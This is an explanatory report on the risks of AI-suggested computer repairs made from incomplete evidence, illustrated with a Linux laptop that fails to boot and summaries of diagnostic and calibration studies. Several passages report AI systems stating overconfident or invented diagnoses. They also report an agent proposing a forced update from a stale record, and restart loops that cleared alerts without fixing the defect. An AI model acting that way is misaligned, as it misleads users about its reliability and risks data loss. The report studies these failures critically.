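# Risks of AI-Suggested System Repairs Made on Incomplete Evidence

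## Repair commands, evidence and the two kinds of assistant

A repair action is a command or procedure that changes a faulty computer to make it work again. Examples range from deleting one stale lock file to rewriting the index of a whole disk. For decades people found such commands in manuals, on forums or through a search engine. Many now ask an AI system instead, often by pasting in an error message, and the system replies with a likely cause and a command to run. If the diagnosis is wrong, the command can delete files, lock the owner out of the machine, or overwrite evidence of the real cause.

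Surveys and usage data give only a rough idea of how common this is, because the figures below don't isolate repairs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts the share of US adults who ever use a chatbot at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. GeekWire (2025) reported that, in Microsoft's analysis of 37.5 million Copilot conversations, desktop use during business hours centred on work and technical questions. Tom's Guide's *Bad news for Google* lists fixing phones and laptops among the jobs that people now take straight to AI.

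### From power-on to login

One error message is weak evidence of what is wrong, because several pieces of software have to work in turn before a computer is usable. *Arch boot process*, a page in ArchWiki, the volunteer-written manual for the Arch version of Linux, describes this sequence in detail. Other Linux systems follow much the same order.

The firmware, a small program on the motherboard and separate from the disk, runs first. On most recent machines it follows the UEFI standard. It keeps a list of boot entries in its own memory, each specifying a program to start and the disk and partition (a section of a drive) that contain it. When this layer fails, the machine typically stops at its settings screen or reports that it has nothing to boot from.

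The bootloader runs next. On UEFI machines, it is usually a file on a small, separate partition. It loads the kernel and a boot image into memory and passes the kernel a line of settings, which normally includes the identifier of the partition that holds the main filesystem. A broken bootloader often results in a bare text prompt instead of the menu, or an error about a missing file.

The kernel is the core of the operating system, the program that all others use to reach the hardware. Its characteristic failure is a "kernel panic", in which the machine shows a screen of technical text and halts. The boot image, called the initramfs on Linux, is an archive of drivers and small tools. Its main job is to find the main filesystem, decrypt it if necessary, and mount it, which means attaching it so that programs can open its files. According to ArchWiki, Arch's standard kernels have no built-in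 driver for NVMe drives, the fast solid-state drives common in current laptops. The boot image supplies that driver, without which the kernel cannot reach the disk even when both are undamaged.

A filesystem consists of files and the records that link their names to blocks on the disk. Damage to those records can make files disappear or prevent the whole filesystem from being mounted.

After mounting the main filesystem, the boot image hands over to a system manager stored there, which starts everything else. Most of that software, including the kernel, was installed from packages, and a package database records which versions the machine has and whether each installation finished. Package problems appear as an update that stops halfway or a program that will not start because a component is missing. Login comes last, when the system checks a name and password against its account files. A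 failure at this stage appears as a refused password.

A single update can affect most of this chain. In the Ubuntu bug report *Updating kernel version when installing nvidia drivers fails*, a kernel package stopped partway through installation. Completing the installation produced a new boot image and then a new bootloader entry. An owner who knows only that "the update broke it" therefore has at least four layers to suspect.

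### One symptom, several causes

A symptom is what the user sees, such as an error message or a failed boot. The cause is the fault behind it, and the two seldom match one to one. Microsoft's *Advanced troubleshooting for Stop error 7B or Inaccessible_Boot_Device* gives nine possible causes for a single Windows error code, including a faulty driver or motherboard, filesystem corruption, a changed firmware setting and an update that never finished installing. In *gave up waiting for root file system device Ubuntu 20.04*, Nasser (2023) reports a boot failure after three days of trying to fix it. The Ubuntu boot screen copied into the report lists wrong boot settings, too short a wait for the disk and missing drivers as "common problems".

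The running example is a home Linux laptop. The owner installs an update, restarts, and gets a screen of text that ends with `Failed to mount /sysroot`. `/sysroot` is where the boot image attaches the main filesystem before handing control to the installed system. The owner types only that line into an AI assistant and asks for a fix. At least four different faults could cause this error.

The new boot image may be faulty. A boot log in Red Hat's *Why am I getting the error mount* has this same line just after "unknown filesystem type 'xfs'". The kernel had no usable driver for XFS, a common Linux filesystem, when it needed one. A contributor to the Ubuntu forum thread *Kernel Panic* got a similar error after a kernel update and traced it to a missing boot image, which should have contained the NVMe driver. The bootloader menu had listed the unbootable kernel without any warning. Starting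 an older kernel and rebuilding the boot image fixed the problem.

The disk identifier may be wrong or missing. *SDLinux*, a support page from the disk-encryption software maker WinMagic, describes a kernel update after which the main partition's identifier was missing from the bootloader's settings. The owner could still mount the filesystem by hand, so the disk and its contents were sound. The previous kernel also still started, as in the Ubuntu case, although the fault was different.

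The filesystem may instead be damaged. In the mailing-list exchange *Failed to mount /sysroot (metadata corruption detected) BO 5209R*, the log has corruption warnings and "Structure needs cleaning" directly before the familiar mount-failure line. The machine's owner had tried all five installed kernels without success.

Finally, the drive may be failing. The log in *Michal Hlavac changed bug 1214428*, an openSUSE bug report, shows read errors, then a failed attempt to reset the NVMe drive, then the same failed mount. These errors don't quite prove that the drive is dying, because the log also includes a suggestion to try turning off two power-saving features.

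There are other possible causes besides these four, and the update may not be responsible. In *Failure to boot after update today*, the owner ran a filesystem check before remembering that they had added a games disk the previous day to the table of filesystems that the machine mounts at startup. Removing that line fixed the problem. In *Fedora 44 Workstation won't boot after latest update*, the cause was entries for shared network folders in the same table. An update often prompts the first restart in days or weeks, so people tend to blame it for problems caused by other changes made since the last restart.

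Meinichi (2026) described a similar case in *Startup failure*, a July 2026 thread on the Arch Linux forum. After a kernel upgrade, the machine timed out waiting for its main disk. An AI system blamed the disk identifier in the bootloader's settings, but Meinichi checked every file that might contain the identifier and they all seemed in order. A volunteer also suspected the identifier at first, but reasoned that the machine had booted before with those settings and that the update might have left drivers out of the boot image. Unlike the AI system, he then asked for the missing facts: whether the fallback boot image worked, what type of filesystem the partition had, and whether it was encrypted. The thread ends without a confirmed cause, so the AI system may have been right.

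### What each adviser has to go on

A technician sitting at the laptop can read the whole screen, and the earlier lines can matter. pprkut (2025) posted the output of a Dell laptop that failed after an AlmaLinux update. The output ends in a kernel panic over a filesystem that would not mount, but a bootloader error near the top shows that the boot image file was not found. Anyone who copies only the panic line leaves out that clue. The standard text of this panic can also mislead. The version in Red Hat's *After update, kernel panic at boot with error* includes advice to supply a correct "root=" option, which means fixing the disk identifier.

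The technician can also try an older kernel, or ask whether the battery ran out during the update. The firmware settings show whether the machine detects the drive, but they reveal an intermittent fault only while the drive is missing. phoenix324 (2025), in *cannot read `/dev/nvme0n1p1' (Input/output error)*, described a drive that disappeared from the firmware's list and came back a few hours later, after which the machine booted normally.

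Many of these observations are read-only checks, meaning commands or screens that report a system's state without changing it. For example, the command `lsblk -f` lists each partition with its filesystem type and identifier. Comparing that list with the bootloader's settings takes a minute and puts no files at risk. When the only symptom is a failure to mount, *Explaining the “No working init found.” boot hang message*, a page by Mohr and Souza in the Linux kernel's documentation, recommends switching on more detailed messages and prescribes no repair at that point.

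A chat assistant is an AI system that suggests commands for a person to run. It has general knowledge of Linux, often extensive, but its information about this laptop is limited to what the owner supplies, which tends to be little. *Helping the Helper* (2026) collected technology questions from 27 people aged 60 to 87, and the most common feature of the questions was that they left out the device type, the operating system or the application. Younger or more technical users may do better. Some assistants can now view a shared screen or a camera picture, and a phone photograph of the full boot screen would have preserved pprkut's clue. A chat assistant can also ask for more information before it answers, as the forum volunteer did.

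An agent is an AI system that runs commands itself, with or without asking first. *EvidenT* (2026), a paper on automated package repair, describes agents as language models combined with external tools, planning and interaction with their environment. An agent with access to the laptop's disk could run `lsblk -f`, read the full boot log if one survived, and look inside the boot image for the driver, without relying on the owner's typing. Such access can be extensive. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of how well agents install research software, gives its diagnostic agent a remote login to the failed virtual machine, a reference script for the correct setup, and the results of the automatic checks.

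The laptop owner can rarely offer as much. An agent installed on the laptop cannot run if the laptop will not start, so the owner first has to boot from a recovery medium (a USB stick or separate partition with its own bootable system) or connect the drive to another computer. Even then, the agent gets only what software can report. A loose connector shows up as a series of read errors, if at all. Fuller access does not guarantee a better diagnosis either. The agents in *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) had incident reports and source code but still tended to commit early to a plausible explanation.

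### Administrator rights

Linux, like Windows and macOS, separates ordinary use from administration. Users with an ordinary account can change their own documents and settings but not the system's files or the raw contents of the disk. The administrator account, called root, can change nearly everything. Owners seldom log in as root. Instead, they put `sudo` before a command and type their password to run that one command with root's powers.

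Most repair commands need root access because they alter bootloader files, the package database, account records, or the disk underneath the filesystem. Rocky Linux's *XFS recovery*, a guide to repairing damaged XFS filesystems, lists root or `sudo` access first among its prerequisites. But a password prompt is a poor guide to danger because some read-only checks also require root. For example, the owner types the same password to view a drive's health report and to erase the drive.

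Root's powers also make it serious to mistake the target, which is the exact disk, partition, file, account or machine that a command will change. Online advice often contains a placeholder such as `/dev/sdXX`, which the owner has to replace with the right device name. A tool may refuse an obviously unsuitable target, but it cannot detect that the owner has entered the wrong one of two valid partitions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* observes that AI advice for Macs relies heavily on typed commands where human advisers would more often choose an app. Typed commands often lack the safeguards built into apps, and few users understand them. The article's evidence is one ChatGPT conversation about malware, in which none of the five recommended procedures did what ChatGPT claimed. That is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, but it shows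 how hard such errors are for a lay reader to spot.

### Copies, and the owner who has none

Three kinds of copy can prevent a wrong command from causing permanent loss. A backup is a separate copy of files from which the owner can restore lost originals. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *World Backup Day* (2026) recommends keeping three copies on two types of storage, one of them off-site, and does not count a backup as proven until someone has restored a file from it. A snapshot is a saved state of a filesystem or virtual machine. It is usually on the same storage as the original, so both can be lost if the drive fails. A disk image is a sector-by-sector copy of a drive, on which a technician can try repairs without touching the original. Red Hat's *Checking and repairing a file system* notes that an image of a filesystem's internal records, made before the repair, can also preserve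 evidence that helps investigators find the cause of the damage.

Many home users have none of these. In a Backblaze survey published by StorageNewsletter (2023), 18% of American computer owners had never backed up their data and only 11% did so daily. In a Western Digital survey of 6,118 people in ten countries, reported by TechSpot, 87% said they back up, manually or automatically, but 63% had lost data. Both companies sell backup services or storage, and neither result shows how many of those backups would restore successfully.

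When an owner has one laptop and no backup, the failed machine holds the only copy of the photographs and is also the only computer available for the repair. Official instructions tend to require things this owner lacks. Rocky Linux's guide calls for a current backup before any repair. Microsoft's begins with installation media and at one point has the reader copy a file from another working computer. Without a second computer, making a recovery medium is difficult, and the owner has to read the assistant's commands on a phone and type them by hand, with the risk that one wrong character in a disk name can change a command's target.

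The owner in the Fedora forum thread *Today's Update Broke my Fedora 43* was better placed, with a recovery USB stick already running. The main filesystem would not mount, Brave's AI suggested corruption, and the owner ran a repair command on the drive before reporting any new backup. The repair worked and the machine booted. The owner attributed the fault to bad sectors on a five-year-old drive. A volunteer then said the owner should have copied the data first, then tested the drive, and only then attempted repairs that write to it, because such repairs can make some of the data on a failing drive irrecoverable.

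## Diagnosis from incomplete evidence

A diagnosis is underdetermined when the available evidence fits two or more causes about equally well. For example, when the laptop stops at `Failed to mount /sysroot`, reading that line more carefully won't show which of the four suspected faults is responsible. An adviser who names one anyway is guessing, perhaps sensibly, from what usually goes wrong with laptops after an update.

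An adviser's evidence can be missing, stale or misread, and each problem has a different remedy. Evidence is missing when the adviser never receives a fact that would distinguish between the possible causes. The laptop owner has this problem, and the remedy is to go back for the rest of the boot screen.

Stale evidence was true when it was recorded but no longer is. Suppose an assistant has saved a note that the main filesystem is on `/dev/sda2`. The owner later adds a second drive, and Linux gives that name to a different partition. Nothing in the note shows that it is out of date, so the owner and the assistant won't notice the error unless they check the machine again.

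An adviser misreads evidence by drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. For example, someone might read all of the Dell output that pprkut posted, including the early error about the boot image, and still blame the filesystem. They have enough output but need to know that the early error explains the late one.

### The laptop example in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion about the cause. It starts from a prior, which is the probability of each cause before the new evidence, and combines it with a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the cause is the real one:

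P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(evidence)

The last term is the sum of the products for all the causes, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured, and are based on the assumption that exactly one of the four causes is at work.

Suppose a laptop fails to start after an update, and the prior probabilities are 0.50 for a faulty boot image, 0.20 for a wrong identifier, 0.20 for filesystem damage and 0.10 for a failing drive. If each cause would produce the observed error line with probability 0.8, Bayes' rule multiplies every prior by 0.8 and then divides by a total of 0.8, which leaves the priors unchanged. An assistant that blames the boot image will be right half the time, whether or not it reads the error line.

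Asking whether the older kernel boots is far more useful. Each kernel normally has its own boot image, so the older one should still boot if the fault is in the new image. But all the kernels depend on the same disk and filesystem. The older kernel is somewhat more likely to boot with a failing drive than with a damaged filesystem, because drive errors can come and go.

| Cause | Prior | Probability that the older kernel boots | After a yes | After a no |
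|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty boot image | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Wrong identifier | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Filesystem damage | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Failing drive | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If the answer is yes, the four products are 0.45, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, which add up to 0.49. The probability that the boot image is the cause is then 0.45 divided by 0.49, or about 0.92. This check is a discriminating test, meaning that its result is likely under one suspected cause and unlikely under the others.

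A no is less conclusive. It nearly rules out the boot image but leaves the identifier and the filesystem tied at 0.37, so the owner needs another check to separate them (a later section covers the order of checks). Averaged over both outcomes, the test raises the chance that the best guess is right from 0.50 to 0.64. All of that gain comes from a no, which makes the owner drop the boot image as the best guess, since a yes gives that guess much stronger support but doesn't change it.

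The result is only as good as the likelihoods. In the WinMagic case, the previous kernel still started despite the identifier fault, and the table lists the probability of that as only 0.05. If it were 0.60, the probability would be 0.75 for the boot image and 0.20 for the identifier. The boot image would still be the best guess, but a one-in-five chance that the identifier is wrong is hard to ignore. Even the failing drive's 0.04 may be too high to ignore if a wrong repair would do enough harm.

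### When the model has little to go on

Language models often have to diagnose from a short description, and they rarely decline. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian for *CloudIR-Bench*. For each incident, they kept only the details from the initial report and removed any sentence that gave away the cause. Models then had to name the cause and propose a fix from the incident's title and a short summary, without asking questions or inspecting the system.

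For 125 incidents, the researchers checked by hand the answers of GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Of the 375 answers about the cause, 99 (26.4%) agreed with the engineers' own account, and only seven of those matched it precisely. Among the 276 wrong answers, the researchers labelled 84 as hallucinations, which contained invented facts, and 73 as reasoning errors. The largest group, 103 answers, was labelled "other", so the labels leave many of the wrong answers unexplained.

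In only 16 of the 375 cases, a model declined to name a cause because it lacked evidence. The scoring counts those refusals as wrong, although refusing may sometimes have been the best response given so little information.

The models' proposed fixes were right about as often, in 97 of 375 cases, but included more hallucinations. The researchers labelled 177 of the 278 wrong fixes as hallucinations. They judged each fix against what the engineers had done, so they may have counted some workable alternatives as wrong.

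In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer, a system that distributes traffic between servers, stopped Google customers from attaching files to support requests. The model blamed the "backend service, API, or database handling file uploads", a typical error that does little more than restate the symptom in technical language. An assistant gives a laptop owner the same kind of answer when it explains a failed mount as "a problem with the filesystem".

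Tran and colleagues attribute these errors partly to sparse context. That is plausible, but they did not vary the amount of context, so their results can't show how much adding context would have helped. The models whose answers were checked by hand are also well behind the current leaders. The researchers also tested the newer GPT-5.2, but they scored its answers only by textual similarity to the engineers' account, and the file-upload answer shows that a wrong diagnosis can score well on that measure.

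A chat assistant has an advantage over the models in this test because the owner can supply missing facts later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives reason to doubt that late facts fully make up for early gaps. The researchers split complete requests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They accept that such conversations can seem unrealistic, so they also split each of 31 requests in seven ways, from two pieces up to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two pieces. Their ability fell only slightly, but they became much less reliable.

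One possible reason is that a model answers the first message as if it were complete, then interprets later facts to fit that answer. For example, an assistant might attribute a mount error to filesystem damage, and two messages later the owner mentions that the older kernel boots. With the illustrative numbers, that fact lowers the probability of filesystem damage from 0.20 to 0.02. If the assistant still recommends a filesystem repair, it has failed to use that fact. Both tested models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle such conversations better.

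### Premature commitment

Premature commitment means settling on one cause before examining plausible alternatives. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) calls it anchoring bias and lists it as one of 16 reasoning failures found in language models' attempts to diagnose faults.

The experiment used 300 faults from two test applications, each made up of many small connected services. For each fault, a model received the resulting alerts and a map of how the system's parts depend on one another, and had to rank three possible causes. The six models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 in two sizes (4 and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Command R+ (104 billion) and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In some of the 48,000 runs, the model answered in a single pass. In others, it investigated step by step, either reacting to each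 result or following a plan made in advance. The DeepSeek model only did single passes because it could not use the investigation tools.

Accuracy was low. The larger Qwen 3 did best, but its three answers included the right component and type of fault in at most 36% of cases for the simpler application and 9% for the more complex one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%. Investigating step by step often did not improve accuracy, and the smallest models did much worse when they had to plan.

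GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the reasoning records for the 16 failures. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled records and found the labels reliable. Records contained 4.6 to 5.1 failures on average, depending on how the model had worked. Records with anchoring were at least 15 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than records without it, or at least 45% less likely in relative terms. Three other failures were similarly associated with wrong answers: going round in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and sticking to a claim after the evidence had contradicted it.

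These figures don't prove that anchoring caused the wrong answers, because a confusing fault could make a model more likely both to fix on one idea and to be wrong. The researchers also chose openly available models that a company could run on its own machines, and the strongest current systems may anchor less. Still, one would expect the link, because a model that never considers the real cause can't find it, however carefully it reasons about the one it chose.

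Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. The models did worse without the logs or the performance measurements, but usually did better without the traces, which record calls between services. The traces were long and noisy, and the models tended to focus on them and overlook other connections in the system. More evidence can therefore increase the risk of misreading. A photograph of the full boot screen is likely to help the laptop owner, but thousands of lines of unsorted log might not.

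### Acting on outdated records

An agent that works on the same machine for weeks may keep notes between tasks, such as which disk holds the backups or which settings the owner wants left alone. These notes save time until something changes and they become outdated. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which write and manage software.

The researchers used an AI model to search 100 real coding sessions for cases in which an agent relied on an old fact despite contrary evidence and something then went wrong. The model found 60 candidates, and the researchers kept 40 after checking the order of events. They did not prove that relying on the old fact caused the trouble in these cases, but the cases suggest that the problem occurs in ordinary use.

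The controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 tasks, of which 125 required an action and 25 required the agent to stop safely. They then repeated the tasks after changing only a single stored record from correct to wrong. The share of correct and safe outcomes fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the share of tasks with an unsafe action rose from 0% to 42.7%.

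Peng and colleagues give an example in which a record lists a branch (a line of development in a shared software project) as unprotected. The project has since protected the branch, but the agent proposes a forced update, which can overwrite other people's work. The proposal would be reasonable if the record were still correct. They point out that an agent can remain confident in such a plan, so a safeguard that asks the user only when the agent is unsure may never be triggered.

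The researchers' own tool, StateWise, looks for the records a proposed action depends on by removing or changing one record at a time and having the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the record matters, and StateWise checks it with a read-only command or asks the developer. It then corrects the stored record, so that the same mistake does not return in the next task, and checks the new plan before anything runs.

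With the wrong records in place, StateWise reached 93.3% correct and safe outcomes, with no unsafe actions. The plain agent reached 80.7% with correct records, so part of StateWise's gain probably comes from something other than repairing the record, perhaps the final check. The researchers built both the tool and the test, and an independent trial might show a smaller benefit. The damage from a single wrong record is more relevant to repairs. A repair agent with an outdated note about which partition is which could choose a sensible command and run it on the wrong partition.

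### Repairs that succeed after a wrong diagnosis

The studies of missing evidence and premature commitment grade what a model says about a fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can repair the fault. Its 90 problems cover site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Each problem introduces one or more faults into a live system running on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and restarts the parts of a cloud service. The faults range from a wrong setting to a disk with unreadable sectors.

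An agent can read logs and measurements and run commands that change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then reports when it has finished the repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the diagnoses against a nine-question checklist, and its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. An automatic check tested whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy again.

The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model, with three runs per problem. Two used Stratus, an agent designed for this work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one and Kimi K2.5 in the other. The other two used coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. The researchers ran all the tests both in a quiet system and in one with harmless, temporary disturbances. Rates of correct diagnosis ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and rates of successful repair from 40.4% to 78.5%. The disturbances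 lowered the diagnosis rate for every combination.

On average, the agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only cluster commands before making their first change, but they tended to treat the first plausible abnormality as the cause. Many checks of the wrong component are less useful than one test that can distinguish between possible causes. In one problem, an online shop's front end lacked a setting that it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus attributed the problem to a low memory limit in another component, and Claude Code attributed it to the monitoring system.

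In another problem, the agents misread the evidence they had. A database had an invalid password, so the program that depended on it kept crashing. The agents could see that the network connection worked but the database connection failed, which suggests a login problem. They often blamed a shortage of memory instead. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still concluded that the problem was memory.

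The disk problem most resembles the laptop case. A faulty disk returned occasional read errors, and databases crashed with "input/output error". In nine runs without disturbances (three each for Stratus, Claude Code and Codex), no agent identified the type of fault. They blamed dropped connections, heavy use or poor error handling in the application. None suggested reading the kernel's messages or the drive's health report, which are standard checks for a failing disk.

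Clark and colleagues then compared the repairs that followed a correct diagnosis with those that followed a wrong one:

| Agent and model | Quiet system: correct diagnosis | Quiet system: wrong diagnosis | With disturbances: correct diagnosis | With disturbances: wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 77% | 44% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% | 86% | 60% |
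| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% | 78% | 39% |

A correct diagnosis clearly helped. Repairs succeeded in 68–89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and 22–62% after a wrong one, with gaps of 25 to 46 percentage points across the combinations. Even so, agents sometimes failed to fix faults they had diagnosed correctly and often fixed ones they had misdiagnosed.

Agents had two common ways of succeeding after a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes they recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that often works, such as a restart. At other times they noticed that the failure had persisted and tried something else. In the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

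A repair can still succeed after a wrong first guess, which is partly good news for someone with a broken machine. But these results come from cloud systems, where repeated attempts are much safer than on a home computer. Engineers design cloud services to survive restarts, and Stratus can undo a change before trying another. A laptop owner with one disk and no backup may not get a second attempt. The 22–62% range therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often a misdiagnosed laptop would recover.

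By the same figures, a successful repair is weak evidence that the initial diagnosis was correct. In the quiet system, Claude Code correctly diagnosed 73% of all cases and 80% of the cases it successfully repaired, so learning that a repair worked should raise confidence in the diagnosis by only seven percentage points. Across all the combinations, about 16% to 36% of successful repairs followed a wrong initial diagnosis.

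In those cases the automatic check confirmed that the fault was gone as well as the symptom. A user normally sees only the symptom. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a simple loop of restarts could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

Similarly, suppose the laptop's drive is failing and one of its bad sectors lies under the new boot image. The assistant diagnoses a faulty boot image, and the owner rebuilds it. The system writes the rebuilt image to a healthy part of the drive, and the laptop starts. The owner and the assistant now have reason to think the diagnosis was right, but the drive is still failing.

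## Confident wording and the user's approval

The owner of a broken laptop usually can't test a diagnosis before acting on it, so the assistant's wording strongly influences what the owner does. An owner is more likely to act on "Your boot image is corrupted" than on "it might be the boot image." But the owner needs to know how often diagnoses like this one are right, and the wording is a poor guide to that.

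A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how strongly it favours an answer. Chat apps rarely show them. The probabilities can differ from both the model's wording and its accuracy. For example, a model can give each of a set of answers a probability of 50%, phrase them all as certain, and get 30% of them right.

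### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure an adviser sounds or claims to be and how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, by which a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

Suppose 100 laptops show the same mount error and follow the illustrative figures from the previous section. The older kernel boots on 49 of them. An assistant that blames the boot image in those cases is right 45 times. On the other 51 laptops it blames the disk identifier and is right 19 times. That makes 64 correct diagnoses out of 100. Three assistants could give exactly these diagnoses and differ only in how sure they claim to be:

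| Stated confidence | Correct diagnoses | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 64 of 100 | 31 points too sure | 0.33 |
| 64% every time | 64 of 100 | Good | 0.23 |
| 92% if the older kernel boots, 37% if not | 64 of 100 | Good | 0.16 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. A wrong diagnosis adds 0.90 to the total if the assistant claimed 95% confidence, but only 0.14 if it claimed 37%.

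An assistant that is right 64% of the time and always reports 64% confidence is well calibrated, but it isn't much help because good and bad diagnoses get the same number. An assistant that reports 92% for some diagnoses and 37% for others lets the owner see when to hold off and check further. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

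### How sure models claim to be

Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. The gap differed greatly between easy and hard questions. One test gave the models only a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models had to estimate the person's age at death and the chance that the estimate was close. When "close" meant within a year, the average stated chance was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models' stated confidence tended to be too low.

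Naming a cause from one error line is hard, so the laptop owner should probably expect overconfidence. That is an extrapolation, since none of the questions concerned computer faults. Overconfidence also varied by type of model. Across the whole age test, models sold as "reasoning" models had a stated confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%, while ordinary chat models had a stated confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%.

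Newer models can do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that a model could only guess at, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among four options and claiming 25% confidence every time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. But five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest and scored 0.367.

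An owner therefore can't assume that their assistant is well calibrated just because the best ones are. Multiple choice also makes the task easier than diagnosing a real fault, because the question lists every possible answer, while an assistant diagnosing a laptop may never think of the real cause.

Asking the assistant "how sure are you?" is less informative than it seems. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is just more generated text, because a model learns from human writing what certainty and doubt sound like but not how far to trust either. The problem is clearest in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct.

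Models do seem to contain better information about whether they are right than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a fairly accurate signal of whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence is nearly unrelated to that signal. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by adjusting them. Developers could build on such results, but a laptop owner has no access to the model's internals.

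### What readers make of the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal probabilities with the estimates of 301 people who read the models' answers and judged how likely each was to be right. The study measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o scored 75–78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59–60%, so the explanations failed to convey most of the information the probabilities held about which answers were right.

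When the researchers varied the wording, readers trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am not sure", which is reasonable. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the added text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Numbered steps and several paragraphs of background may make a suggested repair seem more credible in the same way.

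When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers judged the answers more accurately. Their own quiz answers did not improve, probably because they didn't know enough to find better ones. A laptop owner who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful can leave the disk alone until someone has run another check, an option the quiz did not offer. The models in the study are now old, but there is less reason to think that readers have changed.

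Explicit warnings have had mixed results. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) summarizes earlier research finding that explanations can increase people's reliance on a model and that conveying uncertainty can reduce it. How an app displays the uncertainty also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

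None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate, and people in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. When each reasoning step had a score, people searched the web for 25% of questions, down from 34%, as if they took the scores as a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays may have failed partly because the model's uncertainty estimates were overconfident. If so, a repair assistant that attaches a percentage to each suspected cause could make matters worse unless someone has tested those percentages against real faults.

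### Oakley's trials of AI advice for Macs

In November 2024, for his article *Just asking for advice*, Howard Oakley, who writes free Mac utilities and runs the Mac site The Eclectic Light Company, asked ChatGPT six questions that he had recently answered for magazine readers. When he asked how to make a bootable backup of a Mac, ChatGPT gave instructions that he calls "spectacularly wrong", with an assurance that the result would provide "peace of mind". When he asked how to reset the NVRAM, a small store of startup settings, on a Mac with an M2 processor, it gave a command that normally returns an error, for a procedure that Apple says such Macs don't need.

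He repeated the exercise in December 2025 with Google's AI answers. The Eclectic Light Company's *How good is AI at solving Mac problems?* covers five questions, which he chose because each contained a catch:

- how to reduce the space taken up by "System Data"
- how to reset the permissions on a home folder
- how to identify clone files, which are copies that share storage
- how to run an unsigned app
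- how to remove a protected attribute that can stop a file from opening

The answer about permissions was the worst. Its instructions were to open a password-reset tool and press a button that the tool doesn't have. The startup keys it gave don't work on Macs with Apple's own processors, and the support material it linked to was from 2011. A good adviser would have pointed out that the question was out of date, since Mac users no longer need to reset these permissions (a later section covers the harm that resets can do).

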